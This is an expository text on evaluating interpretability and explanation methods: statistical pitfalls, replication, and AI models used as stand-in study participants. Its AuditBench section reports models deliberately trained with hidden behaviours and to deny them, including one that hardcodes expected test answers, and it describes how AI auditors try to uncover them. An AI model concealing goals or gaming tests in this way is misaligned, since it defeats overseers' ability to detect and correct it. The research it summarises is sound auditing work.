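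Carelessness is especially dangerous when a team hopes to find no difference, because it makes any real difference look smaller. Axelsson points out that researchers who expect two treatments to perform alike therefore have something to gain from a badly run trial. They may also be tempted to present an inconclusive result as evidence that the treatments are equal, a practice that surveys of medical trials have found to be fairly common.

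Researchers can also avoid accepting a null result by leaving it unpublished or searching subgroups until an effect turns up, two of the seven common responses listed in *Promoting Learning from Null or Negative Results in Prevention Science Trials*. One remedy is a Registered Report, for which a journal's reviewers judge the question and methods before the results are known. *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report* recommends explaining how the study will be informative whether or not the data support the hypothesis. For an explanation method, that means deciding beforehand which result would make its inventors withdraw the claim.

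### Many tests, and many answers from few people

Baer and colleagues ran five comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, because each answered a separate question. If no real differences existed and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 1%. All three reductions meet it, with p-values of 0.006 or less. If the five non-inferiority tests are also counted, the threshold falls to 0.5%, and the drop from 85% to 70% narrowly misses it. The inconclusive comparison remains inconclusive at both thresholds.

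A less visible error is to count each answer as a separate participant. Answers from the same person are related, since someone who has worked out the rule gets nearly all of them right. Baer and colleagues correctly reduced each person's answers to a single score. If they had treated the 1,020 answers in each of the top two groups as independent, the standard error would have halved to about 0.021, and the same 6.6-point drop would have looked highly significant (p ≈ 0.001).

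Both participants and test items vary. Some curves are harder than others because the random walk partly hides the peak or valley, so a result based on one set of curves may not hold for another. A model with a term for each person and each item, like the one Dinu and colleagues fitted to their Airbnb results, would account for both kinds of variation. It wouldn't show whether the result holds for a different kind of data, and the explainers in that study ranked differently on two versions of the same dataset.

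### Replication

A study of 919 visits reported that rounding the corners of a website's buttons increased clicks by 55%. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the test on three websites with more than 7 million users in total and found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. A small experiment can reach significance only when its estimate is large, so the significant results of small experiments tend to be exaggerated. A team that reports a 20-point gain from 15 people per group has probably overestimated the gain.

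A replication should therefore be bigger than the original. Kohavi and colleagues cite a proposal to use 2.5 times as many people, which here means about 125 per group. That happens to be the number needed to detect a 6.6-point drop. They also describe judging the outcome against the true effect that the original experiment had a 33% chance of detecting. For the drop from 85% to 70%, that effect is about 4 points. If a large replication found a drop significantly smaller than 4 points, the original experiment would have been too small to provide evidence of a drop.

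Paying 250 participants £3 each would cost £750 before the platform's fees, which is cheap for settling whether a 15% loss of correctness matters. More elaborate studies cost more to repeat. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) estimates that repeating its two experiments would cost about £2,500, or £1,400 to compare one explanation with a baseline. The researchers planned to release even their video tutorials, because the way a tutorial presents an explanation can affect the result.

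Repeating the experiment with the same curves and new people would test whether the result was due to chance, and using new curves would test whether it depended on the ones chosen. The most informative replication would use a real classifier that sometimes makes mistakes, with heatmaps from existing methods, because Lakens stresses that a finding of no worthwhile effect applies only to the manipulation and measure used in the study.

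A reader judging such a study can ask:

- What result would have counted against the claim, and did the team write it down before collecting data?
- How large an effect could the experiment detect with the spread it actually observed?
- Does the confidence interval exclude a useful gain, or only include zero?
- Why did the team choose that margin, and is it small compared with the whole benefit?
- Could scores have moved, or were people already near chance or near perfect?
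- Did any group succeed at the task, and did any group work without an explanation?
- Did the analysis count people or answers?
- Has another team repeated it with new people and new items?

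## Replacing participants with AI models

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so several teams have replaced participants with AI models. They use the models to screen explanations before a human study, to predict how people would respond, or to test explanations that an AI will use. Testing explanations meant for an AI requires no people, but the other uses assume that the models respond as people do, which could be false.

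### Screening explanations before a human study

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a machine-learning model, which they call an agent, to do the participant's task. The agent receives the information a participant would see, such as a person's records with an explanation, and learns the right answers from examples. The team then tests it on new cases. If it does no better with an explanation than without one, the explanation probably contains little information relevant to the task. The agent is a practical version of the ideal decision-maker that Guo and colleagues used to calculate a ceiling.

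The team compared agents with people on three tasks. For predicting a model's output, they took the human results from Hase and Bansal. For the other two, they recruited 80 workers each on Mechanical Turk, 20 per explanation, who practised on 15 cases and were tested on 15 more. In one of these tasks, workers judged whether raising a given feature would raise the model's output. In the other, they judged whether a model's training data contained a planted error, in which the average age replaced the true ages of some high earners. The percentages of correct answers were:

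| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100 | 81.9 |
| | Anchor | 93.7 | 75.8 |
| | None | 88.7 | 70.7 |
| Judge the effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 |
| | SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 |
| | GAM | 63.5 | 45.7 |
| | None | 60.3 | 48.6 |
| Spot the planted error | SHAP | 100 | 67.4 |
| | GAM | 100 | 64.4 |
| | LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| | None | 67.3 | 40.7 |

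A GAM adds up one curve per feature, so people can read the curves directly. The explanations that clearly helped people also gave the agent its highest scores. The agent was far more accurate than people throughout, and Chen and colleagues warn against using its scores to predict people's. With SHAP, the agent spotted the planted error 84% of the time from 10 data points and 100% of the time from 1,000, so the team showed workers in the human study scatter plots of 1,000 points.

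The match on the first task is less impressive than it looks, because the agent received an explanation of each case it had to predict, and LIME's weights largely reveal the answer. Hase and Bansal's design avoided this leak. The human figures also correspond to Hase and Bansal's income records, where LIME helped far more than on film reviews.

An agent can also miss an explanation's harm to people's performance. On the second task, the agent did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did 7 points worse, though that difference was not significant. A positive SHAP score doesn't mean that raising the feature would raise the output. An agent trained on the right answers can learn to discount the score, but a person may read it that way.

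### A simulated user with human limits

In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) deliberately used a weaker stand-in. Their pipeline, XAIsim2real, simulates a user with a decision tree limited to a depth of two and trained on ten examples. To imitate someone under time pressure, they let the tree combine only the two features with the largest weights.

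The researchers made every explanation as faithful as they could, but required some to be sparse (few features), some to be robust (nearly the same for similar inputs), and some to be both. They simulated 18 combinations of task, model and user, then repeated four in which the type of explanation mattered with people. The participants played doctors to imaginary aliens, so that medical knowledge couldn't help. Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension checks, which left about ten per group.

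The tree predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations. Seven were significant among all participants, and none was significant in the opposite direction. The other ten predictions may be wrong, or the study, with ten people per group, may have been too small to confirm them. Under time pressure, none of the five predicted differences was significant, so the study did not confirm the main prediction that sparse explanations would be best.

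Nofshin and colleagues put more weight on the top-scoring half of each group, where 13 of the 17 differences were significant. But that leaves about five people per group, and selecting people by score makes each group look more uniform than it is, so differences reach significance too easily. The choice of test questions also made a match more likely, because the team preferred questions that the tree had answered correctly with the best explanation and incorrectly with the others, though they added other questions as a safeguard.

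The tree sometimes picked the right explanation for a reason that didn't apply to people. It predicted that robust explanations would work best for judging whether an alien's risk score had risen, and people with robust explanations did do well. But their written strategies showed that many of them ignored the explanation and worked out the risk score from the practice examples. Their scores alone would have made the simulation look successful.

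### Language models as stand-in participants

A language model can read the same instructions as a person, so researchers don't have to train a new stand-in for each task. *ConSim* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini models in place of users to evaluate concept-based explanations. It presents the results as an approximation that can justify a later human study, not as a replacement for one.

Hong and Roth asked people and AI judges to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to the same changed questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the same prediction as people 60.1% of the time without GPT-4's explanation and 59.1% of the time with it. GPT-4.1, the stronger judge, agreed with people less often, at about 57% in both conditions.

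Two coins would agree half the time. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. If people and the judge each predict "yes" half the time, c is 0.5 and 60% agreement gives κ = 0.2, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If each predicts "yes" 70% of the time, c rises to 0.58 and κ falls to about 0.05. Either way, the judge is a poor guide to what a person will answer.

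A poor match on single answers would matter less if the judge responded to explanations as people do. GPT-4's step-by-step explanations raised the accuracy of the judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 44% to 74%, while the volunteers gained only 2 points. Most of the judge's gain came from answering more often. Unlike the volunteers, it could decline to guess, which counted as an error. It guessed on 52% of questions without explanations and 85% with them, while its accuracy when it did guess rose only from 84% to 86%. A team that wants to compare a model with people has to give both the same options.

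Exaggerated effects are common in simulations of other human experiments too. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews attempts to validate such simulations and reports correlations of about 0.85 and 0.5 between model and human effect sizes in two collections of studies. But the models overestimated the effects and gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, depending on the model. Such errors make simulations risky even for planning a human study. If a model predicts a gain of 10 points and the true gain is 5, a team relying on the prediction will recruit only a quarter of the participants it needs.

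Developers who only want to know which explanation is best can use a model that somewhat overrates explanations. A model that overrates every explanation by 20 points still ranks them correctly. More generally, a model ranks two explanations correctly as long as its errors on them differ by less than the human results do. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) compares 14 models with people on ranking explanations, using rank correlations across five human studies. It criticizes an earlier test by De Bona and colleagues for covering only one study and for not checking whether the model ranked several explanations correctly.

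*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) notes that simulated answers change with the persona in the prompt, the wording, the order of the options and the response format, so those errors depend on more than the model. A team could try several personas and report only the one that favors its method. Simulated answers may also match those of some people and not others. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), whose title calls simulated users unreliable proxies, recruited real users in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and divided the Americans by age and dialect.

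### Automatic scores for units

In principle, a program could also easily make the choice between two photos that Zimmermann and colleagues gave to people. It would pick whichever test photo looks more like the strongly activating examples, according to a measure of image similarity. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes a computed interpretability index for units and checks it against the share of people who chose correctly.

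Results from AI models that replace participants need to be checked against results from people, because scores computed without people have failed this check before. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) found that metrics based only on a model's predictions were unstable and did not match the human ranking of explanation methods. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) also found that such metrics did not reflect what mattered to people.

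An automated score that matches the human data will also reproduce its faults, for thousands of units instead of hundreds. People can pick the right photo by elimination, and units that are clear with extreme photos are often unclear with milder ones. It would be safer to fit the score to a harder task, such as predicting where in a new photo a feature is active.

### An AI auditor as the user

An AI that audits other models is a real user of interpretability tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess it.

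The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a target, used any tools it had, and then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if a separate model judged any guess correct. The team ran 16 investigations of each target with each of 13 sets of tools, 11,648 in total.

No human study could match that number. An earlier human version had four teams, three of which found the model's hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the supply of auditors limits human versions, and that people can't play again once they have learned the answer. A language model can start each investigation with no memory of the last.

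| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus one of three prompting techniques | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same techniques, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat plus transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat plus steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The prompting techniques make the target continue a reply the investigator began, write the user's next message, or continue plain text. They became useful only when a helper model applied them to many inputs at once.

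Five of the tools, including honesty steering, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, worked with the target's internal activity. On the easiest quarter of the targets, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on another quarter and lowered the success rate by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points on the remaining two quarters, which had stronger training against confession. Over all 56 targets, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

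Some of these tools produced informative output that the investigator failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes:

- The investigator neglected the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without a helper, it never used it.
- The tool distracted it. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone.
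- It couldn't turn a clue into a hypothesis. One target cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked only generic questions about puzzles and code.

A screen like Chen and colleagues' would miss this gap because it trains a separate agent to extract whatever the explanation contains. The autoencoders helped in some cases. On one target sceptical of AI regulation, they raised success from 1 to 8 of 16 runs, though two of the helper-assisted techniques reached 15.

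The scoring is generous because it doesn't penalize nine wrong guesses, whereas nine false alarms in a real audit would waste a lot of time. We also can't tell from the results which tools would help human auditors, because a person may neglect a tool less often than Claude Haiku 4.5 did but would struggle to read a hundred replies at a time.

### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

A planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find by looking inside a model, because training the model on one narrow behaviour can leave obvious traces. *Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026, instead tests tools on odd behaviours that arose by themselves. For example, when shown code containing the function randomNum(max, min), the model Gemma-3-27B gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is 2 to 11. It made this type of mistake in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30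 after an AI investigator renamed the two inputs a and b, so the original names had caused the mistake.

The team collected 1,294 such edits for Gemma. Some changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and the rest by 15 at most. An AI predictor read the conversation and estimated the probability that an edit would matter. In some conditions it could also consult one of three tools that read Gemma's internal activity: an activation oracle, which answers questions about the activity; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes it in sentences; or a sparse autoencoder.

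The score is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen edit that mattered above a randomly chosen edit that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

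No tool improved any predictor's score, and two tools clearly lowered Gemini's. Allowing Opus more tool calls or more output per call didn't help either. A score of 0.81 with a tool would have looked like a success without the conversation-only scores for comparison.

The tools did change the predictor's answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus more often predicted that an edit wouldn't matter. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of the 479 effective edits examined.

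This result is strong evidence that these tools don't help current AI models predict the effect of an edit. It is weaker evidence about their value for other purposes. Anybody who can run Gemma can try the edit, as the team acknowledges. The tools matter most for questions that no edit can answer, such as whether a model recognized, without saying so, that it was being tested. The result also doesn't show that people would gain nothing from the tools. Opus may notice from the code alone that "max" is a misleading name, in which case a tool that reveals this wouldn't help Opus but might help a person who had missed it.

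### What would validate a stand-in

*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* points out that only claims about people require evidence that the model corresponds to people. A company that gives interpretability tools to an AI auditor can test the tools on that auditor. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the auditor, since a newer model may make better use of a tool that Claude Haiku 4.5 ignored.

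If people will use the explanation, the team has to run the same experiment on people and on the AI model before replacing participants with it. The experiment should test both with several explanations, a placebo explanation and no explanation. The team should fix the model, prompt and response format in advance, and use human results that can't have been in the model's training data. It also has to watch the participants work, because some crowd workers pass their tasks to chatbots and the experiment might then compare one AI with another.

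The comparison should be between gains, since a stand-in can be much more accurate than people and still respond to explanations in the same way. For each explanation i, the error is

eᵢ = stand-in's gain − people's gain

Suppose a charity tests an AI stand-in on ten heatmap designs for its bird photos, and the stand-in's errors in predicting human scores have a standard deviation of 6 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 6 × √2, or about 8.5 points. If the stand-in then scores 5 points higher with one new design than with another, the charity learns very little about which design would help people more. A lead of 17 points, or two standard deviations, would be a reasonable basis for choosing. Some of the spread in the errors comes from chance in the human results, so testing small groups of people makes a good stand-in look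 less accurate than it is.

A stand-in that only screens explanations can be less precise, but it must rarely reject one that would have helped. To be 95% confident that it rejects fewer than one in ten of these, a team needs to test it on 29 explanations that have helped people, and it must keep all 29 (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). It must also reject most of the useless explanations, because a stand-in that kept everything would pass the first test. In the three comparisons by Chen and colleagues, explanations clearly helped people in four cases, and the agent favored all four. A stand-in that rejected half of all useful explanations would still keep all four about 6% of the time.

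Few teams have 29 proven explanations. A team with fewer can add one randomly chosen explanation that the screen rejected to each human study it runs. This requires one extra group of participants per study, and over time the results show how often the screen is wrong.
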